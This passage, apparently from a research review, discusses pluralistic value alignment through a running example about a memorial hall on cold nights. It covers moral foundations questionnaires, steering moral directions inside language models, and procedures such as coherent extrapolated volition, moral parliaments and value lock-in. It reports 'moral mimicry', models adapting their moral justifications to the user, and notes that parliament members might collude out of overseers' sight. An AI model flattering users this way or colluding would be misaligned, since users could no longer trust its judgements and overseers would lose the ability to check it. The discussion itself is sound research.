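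Whether the profiles disagree also depends on the weather. If the designers adjust the care rating to suit the night, opening the hall becomes the better choice above a rating of 1.15 under Harbour's profile, 2.18 under the average profile and 3.41 under Hilltop's. All three profiles therefore lead to locking the hall on a mild night rated 1 and opening it on a deadly night rated 4. The AI needs to know the profiles only when the rating is between 1.15 and 3.41.

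### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic. One is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. If the town council asked about the hall, such a model would set out the case for opening it, for locking it, and perhaps for opening it only below a certain temperature.

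Developers could find the reasonable answers by surveying people, grouping similar replies and polling people again on which groups are reasonable. If they misjudged which answers were reasonable, the model could give a fringe opinion the same space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models could report how much support each answer has, though they note that models at the time were bad at this.

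A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective it is given, such as a value, a philosophy or a group's outlook. Foundation profiles fit this kind of pluralism best, because each profile describes a perspective compactly. Steering by group labels is riskier because it can stereotype people. In Zakharin and Bates's American sample, women scored higher than men on care, but sex accounted for only about 3% of the variation, so a model could predict very little about a user's care score from their sex alone.

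Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a population *G*:

P(model answers *y* to *x*) = P(a member of *G* answers *y* to *x*)

This is useful for testing a survey on simulated respondents, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to lock the hall. If 60% of residents wanted the hall open, the AI would lock people out on four nights in ten, chosen at random. A distributional model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

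Sorensen and colleagues suspected that the usual training on human preferences makes models worse at matching a population's answers. They compared several models before and after such training, using multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a personality questionnaire. They measured the gap between the model's answers and people's with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers to the opinion questions rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The distance rose in nearly all the comparisons. GPT-3 was an exception on the personality questions, but the researchers weren't sure its two versions were a proper before-and-after pair. These models are old, so the size of the gap may be different now.

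### Whose answers count

Researchers have since built systems for all three kinds of pluralism. One of them, Modular Pluralism, combines a general model with separate models for different communities, and uses another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give several perspectives.

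In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works in and around this field. Only 29 both pursued one of the three kinds of pluralism and checked the results against a defined group of real people. Four of those 29 concerned Overton pluralism, and all four treated the population as a single group. By this count, researchers know little about whether a model covers the range of opinion within a country, an age group or a religion.

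Wu and Bodhwani give an example of why the choice of group matters. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is badly wrong about both, but its overall prediction of 50% is correct. In the town, such a model would predict that Hilltop wants the hall open and Harbour wants it locked.

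Dividing people into smaller groups exposes such errors but makes the estimate for each group less precise. If researchers split 830 respondents by sex, six age bands and four regions, the 48 groups would average about 17 people each. An estimate that half of a group that size favours opening the hall would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation, which fits a system to each individual user, as a kind of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two, because a system could please every user and still misrepresent what the population thinks. The distinction matters for the hall because its doors are either open or locked for everyone. A perfect profile of each resident would show the AI exactly how the town disagrees, but the AI would still need a procedure for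 choosing between the residents' views.

### Whether equal scores mean equal concern

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people who are equally concerned about something give the same answers whichever group they belong to. One MFQ-1 statement about loyalty, "I am proud of my country's history", shows how this can fail. A Black American and a White American might be equally loyal to their country but answer differently because that history affected their families differently, and the questionnaire would wrongly record a difference in loyalty.

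MFQ-1 has failed tests of this kind. Zakharin and Bates, in their work on its structure, cite a study of Black and White Americans which found that researchers couldn't assume the two groups' scores were comparable. They also cite a meta-analysis in which foundation scores had almost no correlation with politics in Black samples, although the link with politics is the theory's best-known result. A study of 27 countries found little support for the questionnaire's division into five foundations.

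The division often fits poorly within a single country too. Researchers judge it with a comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is the usual minimum. The five-foundation model scored only 0.824 among 26,014 Americans. Zakharin and Bates collected results for various versions of the model, and the scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. The highest came from researchers who used only the questions about relevance. Zakharin and Bates's own seven-foundation model, which splits purity as well as loyalty, fit well and held up in four further samples, including American, Australian and Chinese ones.

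Atari and colleagues wrote MFQ-2 partly to fix these problems. It may well be better, but developers would still have to test it in every population they plan to compare, because small biases matter. If people in one town answer two of the six loyalty statements one point lower for reasons unrelated to loyalty, the town's score falls by 0.33, a third of the standard deviation in the American sample.

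Changing the questionnaire can also change people's coordinates, even if their values stay the same. Several large studies with MFQ-1 found that women scored higher than men on purity, but Zakharin and Bates found no such difference with MFQ-2 in the United States or the United Kingdom. They suggest that women scored higher on MFQ-1 because they tend to be more easily disgusted and MFQ-1 included statements about disgust, which MFQ-2 leaves out.

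MFQ-2 has its own trouble at the ends of the scale. With care scores bunched near the top, someone one standard deviation above the American average already gets about 4.9, which leaves almost no room to separate caring people from extraordinarily caring ones. A nurse who gives away half her salary and a neighbour who gives something at Christmas could both score 5. Purity has the opposite problem, with the most common score near the minimum of 1. In the memorial example, care counts three times as much as any other foundation, so the AI would depend most on the score that distinguishes least between people at the top. (Binding scores are also higher among older people, so a profile may need updating as its owner ages.)

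### Ratings and forced choices

The formula for the hall treats people's ratings as weights, but a rating of 4 for care and 2 for purity doesn't mean someone would give up two units of purity for one of care. The numbers are also partly arbitrary, because they depend on how the answers are labelled. On a milder night with a care rating of 2, the American averages give locking the hall a score of 11.71 and opening it 10.98. If the designers had labelled the same five answers 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, opening would have scored higher, by 7.98 to 7.71, even though every respondent had ticked the same boxes.

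A more direct method is to make people choose. In *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (Ahluwalia-McMeddes, Moore and colleagues, 2024), 75 British students had to decide quickly between short descriptions from different foundations, for instance whether it is worse to be cruel or promiscuous. Each student made 160 choices and also completed MFQ-1. On average, they chose the care option 70% of the time, fairness 57%, loyalty 46%, purity 39% and authority 37%.

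The choices and the questionnaire agreed only moderately. The researchers used Kendall's τ to compare each student's two rankings of the five foundations. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one reverses the other. The average was 0.50, which means that about three-quarters of the pairs of foundations came in the same order in both rankings. One student's τ was −0.89, close to a complete reversal.

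| Foundation | Correlation between choices and MFQ-1 scores |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | 0.55 |
| Purity | 0.53 |
| Care | 0.47 |
| Authority | 0.30 |
| Fairness | 0.20 |

The correlations for authority and fairness were not statistically significant. The care questions had a reliability of only 0.38 in this sample, so measurement error probably made the agreement on care look weaker than it is. Measurement error is less able to explain the fairness result, because a reliability of 0.55 would still have allowed a correlation of about 0.7 with a perfect measure of choice. However, the sample is small, and choosing quickly between phrases is different from deciding what to do.

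The choices also predicted political attitudes in ways that MFQ-1 missed, which suggests that they contain information about people's priorities. But they don't show how strongly people care about each foundation. Each choice favors one foundation over another, so everyone's scores average 50%. Someone who cares a lot about every foundation would get the same scores as someone who cares little about any of them, if their priorities were the same. The choices also don't show how much cruelty would outweigh a given amount of promiscuity. For the hall, the AI needs to know how cold it must get before Hilltop's residents would open the doors, and neither method measures that kind of tradeoff.

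### Other maps

The six scores in MFQ-2 are one possible set of coordinates. Researchers who study language models often use a different six, which treat fairness as a single foundation instead of splitting it as MFQ-2 does, and include liberty as the sixth. A model's score from one set can't be compared directly with a person's score from the other, and a designer who used MFQ-2 would have no place to record that someone hates being told what to do.

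Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values covers more than morality. As Kierans and colleagues describe it, its main dimensions are self-transcendence, conservation, openness to change and self-enhancement. It could capture a user's ambition or love of novelty, which an assistant would need to know about to plan careers or holidays. Most of these dimensions would be irrelevant to the hall.

The AI's decision for Hilltop would depend on which theory of morality its designers used, even if the residents' values stayed the same. Curry and colleagues' theory, morality-as-cooperation, has no place for purity. If the designers drop purity from the formula, Hilltop's score for locking the hall falls from 14.80 to 11.60, below its 13.30 for opening it. Curry and colleagues also object that moral foundations theory leaves out heroism. Adding heroism could reverse the result again, since the memorial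 honours soldiers and many of Hilltop's residents presumably admire bravery.

Evolutionary theory offers some help in deciding how many coordinates there are. In Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, pairs of players repeatedly choose between two actions, and the payoffs stand for reproductive success. A player doesn't simply pursue the payoffs, though. Each has a moral principle that adds psychological rewards or penalties to them:

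what the player pursues = payoffs + moral adjustment

Avataneo and colleagues wrote one mathematical rule for each of the original five moral foundations. The fairness rule, for example, adds a reward to outcomes in which the two players do equally well. They proved that no two of these rules are equivalent, and that together the five can produce every evolutionarily stable moral adjustment in such games. A principle is evolutionarily stable if the people who hold it do at least as well as everyone else, even when a few newcomers arrive with a different principle.

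Either of two pairs of foundations, each with one individualizing and one binding foundation, can replace all five. Avataneo and colleagues also proved that every game has at least two stable principles, so people with different moralities can coexist without selection removing either. This is good support for the pluralists' claim that moral differences aren't just errors that will eventually disappear, but weaker support for any particular list of foundations, because the model reduces care and purity to adjustments in a table of four outcomes.

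Using only two coordinates would make profiles easier to measure, but it would hide differences such as the one in Hilltop, where residents score fairly high on care and low on equality. If the AI replaced both scores with their average of 2.95, it would need a care rating of about 4, instead of 3.41, before it opened the hall for them.

### How language models score

An unsteered model also has a foundation profile of sorts. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, measured it in 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model read 116 one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a student copying answers in an exam or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year, and rated how wrong each was from 0 to 4. Kirgis averaged ten answers per question or, where the company disclosed them, used the model's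 probabilities for each rating to compute a weighted average. He then compared the results with ratings of the same descriptions by a nationally representative sample of Americans, from a study published in 2015.

The models ranked the descriptions in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller ones, with even less weight on loyalty and authority and even more on care, fairness and liberty.

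Kirgis calls the results preliminary and doesn't claim to know what caused them. Since models from the same company had similar profiles, he thinks the companies' training on human feedback could be responsible. The loyalty result may have a simpler explanation, since many of the loyalty cases set loyalty against honesty, and companies deliberately train their models to be honest. The people in the comparison were surveyed about a decade earlier, so their differences from the models could also reflect changes in public opinion since then. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so the trend may not have continued.

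If the drift is real, the models' default position would be closer to Harbour's than to Hilltop's. Someone from Harbour could use such a model without adjusting it, while someone from Hilltop would have to know that it needed steering and how to steer it.

### From answers to actions

A model's answers to a moral questionnaire are poor evidence of how it will judge a particular case. Kierans and colleagues report that when researchers gave models both the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a set of concrete violations, each model was consistent within each test, but its results on the two tests conflicted. The British students' ratings and choices didn't match very well either, so people have this problem too. The mismatch matters more for a model if its questionnaire scores are used directly to control its behavior.

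Models may also change their moral justifications to suit the user's apparent identity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence of this "moral mimicry". A steerable model is supposed to do something close to this on request, but when nobody has requested it, a developer can't tell whether a score describes the model or the user it is adapting to.

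A model that makes the right decisions doesn't necessarily have the right values either. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how well models follow different organisations' ways of making decisions. In one of the areas it covers, some models matched the organisation's decisions about equally often but differed greatly in how closely they followed its reasoning. Such models could make different decisions in unusual cases.

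Even if a model acted on its scores, they might not be enough to determine what it should do. The same fairness score is compatible with conflicting decisions, as Kierans and colleagues say of care. Suppose the hall has eight beds and twelve people want them. The AI could hold a lottery, put the sickest first, favour those who helped to set up the beds, or take people in the order they arrived. Each method is fair in some sense, and each could leave different people outside. MFQ-2's separate scores for equality and proportionality narrow the options a little, but they don't settle whether to use the lottery or the queue.

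The reviewers found no existing benchmark that tests everything they think moral competence requires. Some benchmarks measure less than their creators say they do. One defines moral reasoning as applying principles to reach justified conclusions, but scores models on how well their foundation patterns match people's. Kierans and colleagues want separate tests for whether a model shares people's values and whether it can apply a moral principle correctly, with examples written by experts in each ethical theory. They also point out that a model must first identify which facts matter. For the hall, it might matter that the by-law was passed after a fire in which people died, and no score for authority would lead the AI to check this.

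This criticism is strongest against people who treat a foundation profile as a complete moral guide. A pluralist can reply that a profile was only meant to describe what someone cares about. That reply is fair, but it means that an AI needs much more than a profile before it can act.

### Adjusting the foundations inside a model

If questionnaires are unreliable, developers could look inside the model instead. Each layer of a language model represents the text it reads as a long list of numbers. Yu and colleagues showed about 200 scenarios per foundation to 14 models. For each foundation, they averaged the numbers for its scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that represents a foundation such as care or loyalty.

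To check whether these directions matched the foundations, the researchers tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, which had only learned to predict text, each direction separated posts about its foundation from posts about ordinary social norms, though sometimes only slightly. The reported minimum corresponds to ranking a pair of posts correctly a little over 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Later training affected the directions differently across models, strengthening care in the smaller Llama model and weakening all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model.

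Yu and colleagues then added different amounts of a foundation's direction to a model's activations while it answered MFQ-2. Loyalty scores, for example, rose and fell almost linearly with the amount of the loyalty direction. This worked for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, which comes close to giving a pluralist a way to adjust each coordinate.

However, turning up the binding foundations also made models' answers more conservative and shifted their scores on a Schwartz questionnaire. The experiment measured success mainly with MFQ-2 itself, and models' results on this kind of questionnaire conflict with their judgements of concrete cases. So it doesn't show that a model with its loyalty turned up would keep the hall locked.

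Yu and colleagues also take the separate directions as evidence that human morality has several dimensions, contrary to psychologists who think it all comes down to harm. This conclusion seems premature, because people use different words to write about betrayal and filth, and a model could learn to tell the topics apart even if people judged both by the harm they do.

Adding up separate foundations may not capture how models represent conflicts between them. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect each of six foundations inside three fairly small models. The classifiers' six directions were distinct but overlapped somewhat, with an average similarity of 0.26, where 1 would mean identical directions. The average for a matched set of non-moral concepts was 0.013. The foundations showed no sign of falling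 into individualizing and binding families. But six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would occur by chance one time in ten.

Reblitz-Richardson then looked at dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. If a model represented this dilemma as care plus authority, its direction should be a mixture of the care and authority directions. The two relevant foundations explained 2.7 times as much of a dilemma's direction as a mismatched pair did, but left most of it unexplained. Some of the remainder is probably noise, because there were only 20 scenarios for each kind of conflict and the classifiers had over 2,000 parameters. If the rest is real, turning up care and authority separately won't reliably determine what a model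 does when they clash.

The formula for the hall makes the same assumption about people, that their view of a conflict is the sum of their views of its parts. The council could avoid the assumption for a decision that comes up every winter by asking residents how cold it has to be before the doors should open. Foundation profiles would be more useful for requests nobody had thought to ask about, but the council would have the least evidence that the profiles worked in those cases.

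## Procedures for correcting values when the standard is disputed

The memorial hall's designers can use foundation profiles to show how Hilltop and Harbour differ, but the profiles don't show whether residents of either neighbourhood should change their minds. An AI could correct people's moral mistakes if everyone accepted the same standard for judging them, but people don't. Some researchers therefore propose procedures, hoping that people who disagree about the answer can still agree on how to look for it.

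The table compares five of them. (A credence is a degree of confidence, expressed as a probability.)

| Procedure | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) | The minds of all living people | Predict what they would want with more knowledge, thought and time together | Whatever their predicted wishes agree on |
| Limited extrapolation | People's current values | Idealise them in the same way, but stop early | Conclusions that people can still assess |
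| Moral parliament | Several moral views, often with a credence for each | Let delegates bargain and vote | A decision, or no action |
| Role norms | The claims of everyone whom an AI's role affects | Negotiate | Rules for that role |
| Learning from moral progress | Records of past moral change | Find a direction and continue it | A forecast of better values |

### What people would want if they knew more

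*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A respects his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

CEV extends this in four ways. In the sister's case, if she knew more, she might know that the nursing home has a day job her brother could do. If she thought faster, she might see that her message could ask for a transfer. If she were more the person she wishes she were, she might no longer fear a family quarrel. And if she had grown up farther together with other people, including the residents' families, she would have spent years discussing such cases with them. Yudkowsky adds this last condition because people don't form their values alone.

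The AI would make such a prediction for everyone alive and act where the results cohere. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, self-contradictory one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. According to a later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI should not intervene where wishes don't cohere. If nearly everyone would want not to be killed by an AI but people would still differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and not interfere with the choice of toppings. If nothing cohered, the designers should suspect that their method of extrapolation is flawed.

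Yudkowsky first proposed that an AI acting on people's extrapolated wishes should need less agreement to forbid something than to require it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake greatly, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the same essay, he decided against building in this rule from the start, because demanding too much agreement could stop people from improving the procedure.

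That change of mind helps explain a common claim, which *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* repeats, that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He did call the essay obsolete, but he was correcting a narrower point. He had confused CEV as a permanent way of running the world with CEV as a first step, in which the AI asks what procedure people would want and may then replace itself. He also argues that the first step has to be collective, because separate wishes could never rewrite the rules for how people affect one another, while a collective procedure could later choose to give each person separate wishes.

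Arbital recommends CEV only for an extremely advanced AI that its makers can already align with very complicated targets, so CEV is not a method for today's assistants. Arbital suggests that the makers first build a system for limited tasks.

### Whether extrapolated wishes converge

Fred's case makes extrapolation look easy because one fact settles it. Moral reflection could instead drive people apart. Suppose the sister sides with family in 55% of her judgements about cases like her brother's, and her closest friend does so in 45%. Each wants to be consistent, so she reviews every judgement by recalling three of her judgements at random and adopting the majority's verdict. If a share *x* of her judgements favours family before a round of review, the share afterwards is:

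new *x* = 3*x*² − 2*x*³

| Rounds of review | Sister's judgements that favour family | Friend's judgements that favour family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 61% | 39% |
| 4 | 74% | 26% |
| 6 | 92% | 8% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Both women end up with consistent values, but their ten-point difference has grown into almost complete disagreement. Their starting intuitions, whether inherited or learned, have determined where reflection takes them. Real reflection need not work like this. If both learned that the brother would prefer a day job, they might agree on the message at once. CEV is therefore more likely to converge when people disagree about facts than when they give different weights to the same considerations.

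The designers' choices can matter as much as people's intuitions. Suppose a third woman starts at 56%. If the AI extrapolates the three separately, two end up favouring family and one doesn't. If it first lets them pool their judgements, the average is 52%, and all three end up favouring family. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each acceptable by its own standards. He is content with that as long as the result is a good place to live, but people who disagree about values may also disagree about what makes a place good to live in.

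Arbital defends the procedure by comparing it to two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron but could still agree to let an AI work it out by sound methods. The comparison shows why a procedure can be easier to accept than an answer, especially before anyone knows the answer. It is weaker as evidence that the procedure will succeed, because both physicists already think the electron has one mass, whereas the sister and her friend may doubt that family has one correct weight.

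### Who could stop an extrapolation

In CEV, people as they are now have no direct vote on whether the conclusions are right. Their extrapolated selves can object, and if those selves wouldn't want the procedure to run, the AI is supposed to replace itself with something else or shut down. This helps if the AI correctly predicts that people would regret an outcome. It doesn't help much if the AI predicts their wishes badly, because the same errors would lead it to conclude that nobody objects.

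Yudkowsky considers a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. Without a judge, a small error in the program might destroy the world before anyone noticed. But he also explains that a judge who vetoed everything shocking would block moral improvements along with disasters. Even many abolitionists in 1800, for example, would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had seen the America of 2000. Limiting the judge to yes or no is a compromise, since the judge can stop the AI but can't rewrite its conclusions to suit themselves.

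A second check is for the case in which the AI predicts people correctly and the majority's wishes are terrible. Suppose 90% of extrapolated humanity would happily own artificial slaves who can suffer. Arbital describes a possible safeguard:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, who can only accept or reject the first result.
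3. If they reject it, the AI starts again from everyone's wishes but leaves out any part of a person that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' extrapolated selves vote again, and the AI shuts down if they still say no.

This would protect the slaves if the contributors' extrapolated selves cared about them. It would also give a small group a veto over everyone else, which is close to the power CEV was meant to keep from programmers.

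People can also dispute whose wishes an AI should extrapolate. Arbital favours including all living people, partly because the boundary is simple and partly because living people can protest if the project leaves them out. Animals and the dead would depend on living people who care about them. A commenter on the page replied that people defend other boundaries too. One person might want equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, a rich person might want weight in proportion to present influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations.

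### Stopping part of the way

An AI could stop extrapolating people's wishes before they converge. Dearnaley suggests this in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* for evolved values that serve people badly in modern conditions. The AI would first look for an easy fix, such as a better drug against overeating. Failing that, it would discuss with people what they would want if they met Yudkowsky's conditions and were also better evolved for their present surroundings, "but perhaps only more by a certain distance".

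He doesn't say how to measure that distance, but Yudkowsky offers a rough scale. A conclusion is at short distance if you would readily agree with it once someone explained it. It is at medium distance if you would need lengthy education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect, and at long distance if your present self couldn't understand it at all.

The sister would probably accept immediately that the message should mention the day job. It might take her a year of volunteering at the home to conclude that silence about a sleeping carer is a kind of betrayal. An AI limited to short distance could tell her about the job but would have to leave the second conclusion to her. She could object at every step and refuse if the AI had misjudged her. Yudkowsky recommends roughly this limit when one person helps another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should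 accept his answer, because people are bad at predicting what someone else would eventually conclude and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good.

In the reflection example, stopping after two rounds would leave the two women 22 points apart instead of almost 100. Stopping early limits how far the AI can magnify a small difference, but it also leaves more of people's present mistakes uncorrected. If a slaveholder readily agreed to treat his slaves less harshly but to nothing more, the AI would help him do only that. The people he enslaved would have no say unless the procedure also consulted them.

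### Seats for moral views

A moral parliament gives several moral views a share of the decision now, without trying to determine where reflection would end. Arbital describes a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each view has limited influence and much of it can go to the decisions that matter most under that view. In the simplest arrangement, the credence assigned to a view determines its number of seats.

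Suppose the assistant has to decide whether to send the sister's message, and divides its credence among three views. Family duty (55%) opposes sending it. Equal concern for everyone (30%) and a special duty to protect dependent people (15%) both favour sending it. Each view gets one of the parliament's 100 seats for each percentage point of credence.

A debunking argument would change the credences. The table shows the results of multiplying the credence of each affected view by 0.7 or 0.5, then rescaling all the credences to total 100.

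| Effect of the argument | Family duty | Equal concern | Protecting dependants | Seats for sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 55 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Weakens family duty by 30% | 46 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Halves family duty | 38 | 41 | 21 | 62 |
| Halves family duty and equal concern | 48 | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| Halves all three views | 55 | 30 | 15 | 45 |

Under a simple majority rule, even the weaker argument against family duty is enough for the message to be sent. My Favorite Theory, another rule Dale and Saad discuss, follows the view with the highest credence. Under that rule, the message would be sent only in the third row, because family duty still has the highest credence in all the others.

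The last row shows a weakness of this arrangement. An argument that discredits all three views equally leaves the seats unchanged, so the assistant would act as before despite having much less reason to trust any of them. A designer could reserve some seats for doubt, or for views she had dismissed. Dale and Saad point out that debunking may require this, since someone who becomes less sure of her own morality must take seriously some views she once considered too implausible.

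Bargaining can improve on a plain vote. With 46 seats, the family-duty delegates would lose, so they might offer to support a message that asks for a transfer. The other delegates could accept, since the residents would be just as safe, and the brother would keep an income.

However, any bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original proposal, according to Arbital, a delegate chosen at random would then decide everything. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in this. Suppose 99 of 100 delegates want a future that they all value at 1, while the last one truly wants a future that the others value at −100. For those 99, the expected value of failed talks is:

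0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would be better off with a future they value at 0. The last delegate can therefore demand nearly everything in return for not doing harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out starting from a random dictator, and adds that anyone who could miss the flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### A parliament that does nothing by default

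The parliament that Dale and Saad favour avoids this threat because it acts only when its members largely agree. Its members are AIs with different outlooks, such as a utilitarian and a defender of common-sense morality, rather than moral views with seats in proportion to their credence. Each AI can act in the world only by voting. Dale and Saad expect members with sufficiently different outlooks to fall for different bad arguments, so a bad debunking argument would rarely persuade them all.

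One proposed test uses three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, each adjusted to hold a different outlook. Researchers would show the copies invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how they evolved. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without being told that the person was imaginary. Killing would require all three votes, so the system would pass if any copy voted against it.

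The protection depends on how different the members are. If a bad argument has a 10% chance of persuading each of three members, and their mistakes are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of persuading all three. If they are so similar that they always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 10%. Three copies of one model could easily be closer to the second case, even if they use different moral theories.

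Members of the parliament could debate before voting, which might make their reasons clearer to human overseers but could also encourage groupthink and collusion. People could keep a veto and replace members who had judged badly. Dale and Saad expect most of the parliament's errors to be failures to act, which people can often correct later.

But failing to act isn't always safe, and they admit that the approach loses much of its appeal in combat or on a highway. A nursing home at night is similar. If the assistant's parliament required 75 of its 100 seats to approve sending the message, none of the debunking arguments in the table would be enough. The assistant would keep silent, as family duty recommended, and another resident might fall before anyone changed the members' minds.

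### Norms for each role

Designers could avoid much of this dispute by adopting the proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) that an AI should follow norms suited to its social role, which the people with a stake in that role have agreed on. A judge, a nurse and a defence lawyer already work under different norms, and no one has to rank all human values to write those norms.

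The sister's assistant handles correspondence. Its norms might require it to keep her secrets, help her write a difficult message, and never send an accusation she hasn't approved. A system that monitors the nursing home's corridors could instead be required to alert a second staff member whenever a resident has been on the floor for two minutes. Together the two systems would protect the residents without either deciding how much loyalty a sister owes her brother.

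Anyone affected by the role could in principle object, and the parties could change a bad norm at their next meeting, but the agreement depends on who attends. If the nursing home's owners and the software company negotiate the monitoring rules without the residents, they may agree on ten minutes because false alarms cost money. Norms also give little guidance for roles that nobody has negotiated, and an assistant that both advises the sister and works for the nursing home would have conflicting duties. The procedure suits ordinary assistants much better than a system powerful enough to shape everyone's future, because no existing role defines what such a system should do.

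### Freezing values and letting them drift

A procedure that makes change difficult risks preserving today's errors. Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, warns that fixed objectives could carry present limitations into more capable systems, so developers must be able to update whatever represents morality inside an AI. Even that may not be enough, because others could keep using and copying the old version after developers release a better one, and outdated values would then persist across a population of systems.

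Values could also become fixed without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from what those users write. It defines lock-in as a state in which some ideas, values or beliefs have become dominant and persistent. The paper hypothesizes that the loop will reduce diversity and may lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. It formalizes this with a Bayesian model of how people revise their beliefs in response to evidence.

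A calculation separate from that model shows how confidence could grow without new evidence. Suppose a group is 60% confident that loyalty to family should come first, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A chatbot learns this opinion from them and repeats it. They mistake the chatbot for an independent source as reliable as themselves, so they multiply their odds by 1.5. The next chatbot learns from their increased confidence, and they make the same mistake.

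| Chatbots consulted | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 2 | 5.06 | 84% |
| 3 | 25.6 | 96% |

People who realised that the chatbot was repeating their own opinion would stay at 60%. The danger therefore depends on how much users trust a model and how many other sources they have, and researchers would have to measure both. The hypothesis is also harder to apply to values than to facts. People who disagree about loyalty won't agree on whether the group has settled on a false belief, though they could agree that its views have become less diverse.

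The opposite danger is that values drift and nobody checks where they are going. Arbital points out that an AI can't find better values just by predicting what people will think in a thousand years. Its own actions would influence their views, and even if they didn't, people might by then have altered their brains to be blissfully happy and care about nothing else. The page suggests counting a change as an improvement only if it comes from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

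ProgressGym looks for the direction of improvement in historical moral data. This could help an AI avoid treating the values of one decade as final, but a trend is not necessarily progress. A system given data from the early twentieth-century United States, when eugenic laws were spreading from state to state, might have forecast more of them. In the surveys of 94 societies, acceptance of homosexuality rose quickly while support for equal rights for legal immigrants seems to have fallen. A system that continued both trends would widen moral concern for gay people and narrow it for immigrants. Its designers would need a moral standard from outside the data to call only one of these trends progress.

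Arbital's three sources of improvement are a starting point for judging whether a change in someone's values is a correction. Someone who accepts gay marriage after hearing a good argument about fairness has changed in one of the approved ways, whereas someone who turns against immigrants because of invented crime figures hasn't. But eugenicists also thought they were following new facts and better arguments, so someone still has to judge whether the facts are true and the arguments good.

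The lock-in loop makes correcting values harder for every procedure that starts from people's current values, because an AI may already have influenced them. Using only values recorded before chatbots became common would miss everything people have learned since, so developers could instead keep that older record for comparison. Every few years, they could show a sample of users how their answers had changed and which changes followed the AI's advice, then ask whether the users stood by those changes. If users disowned a change, developers could restore the earlier version of the AI, provided they had kept it and people were still willing to use it.
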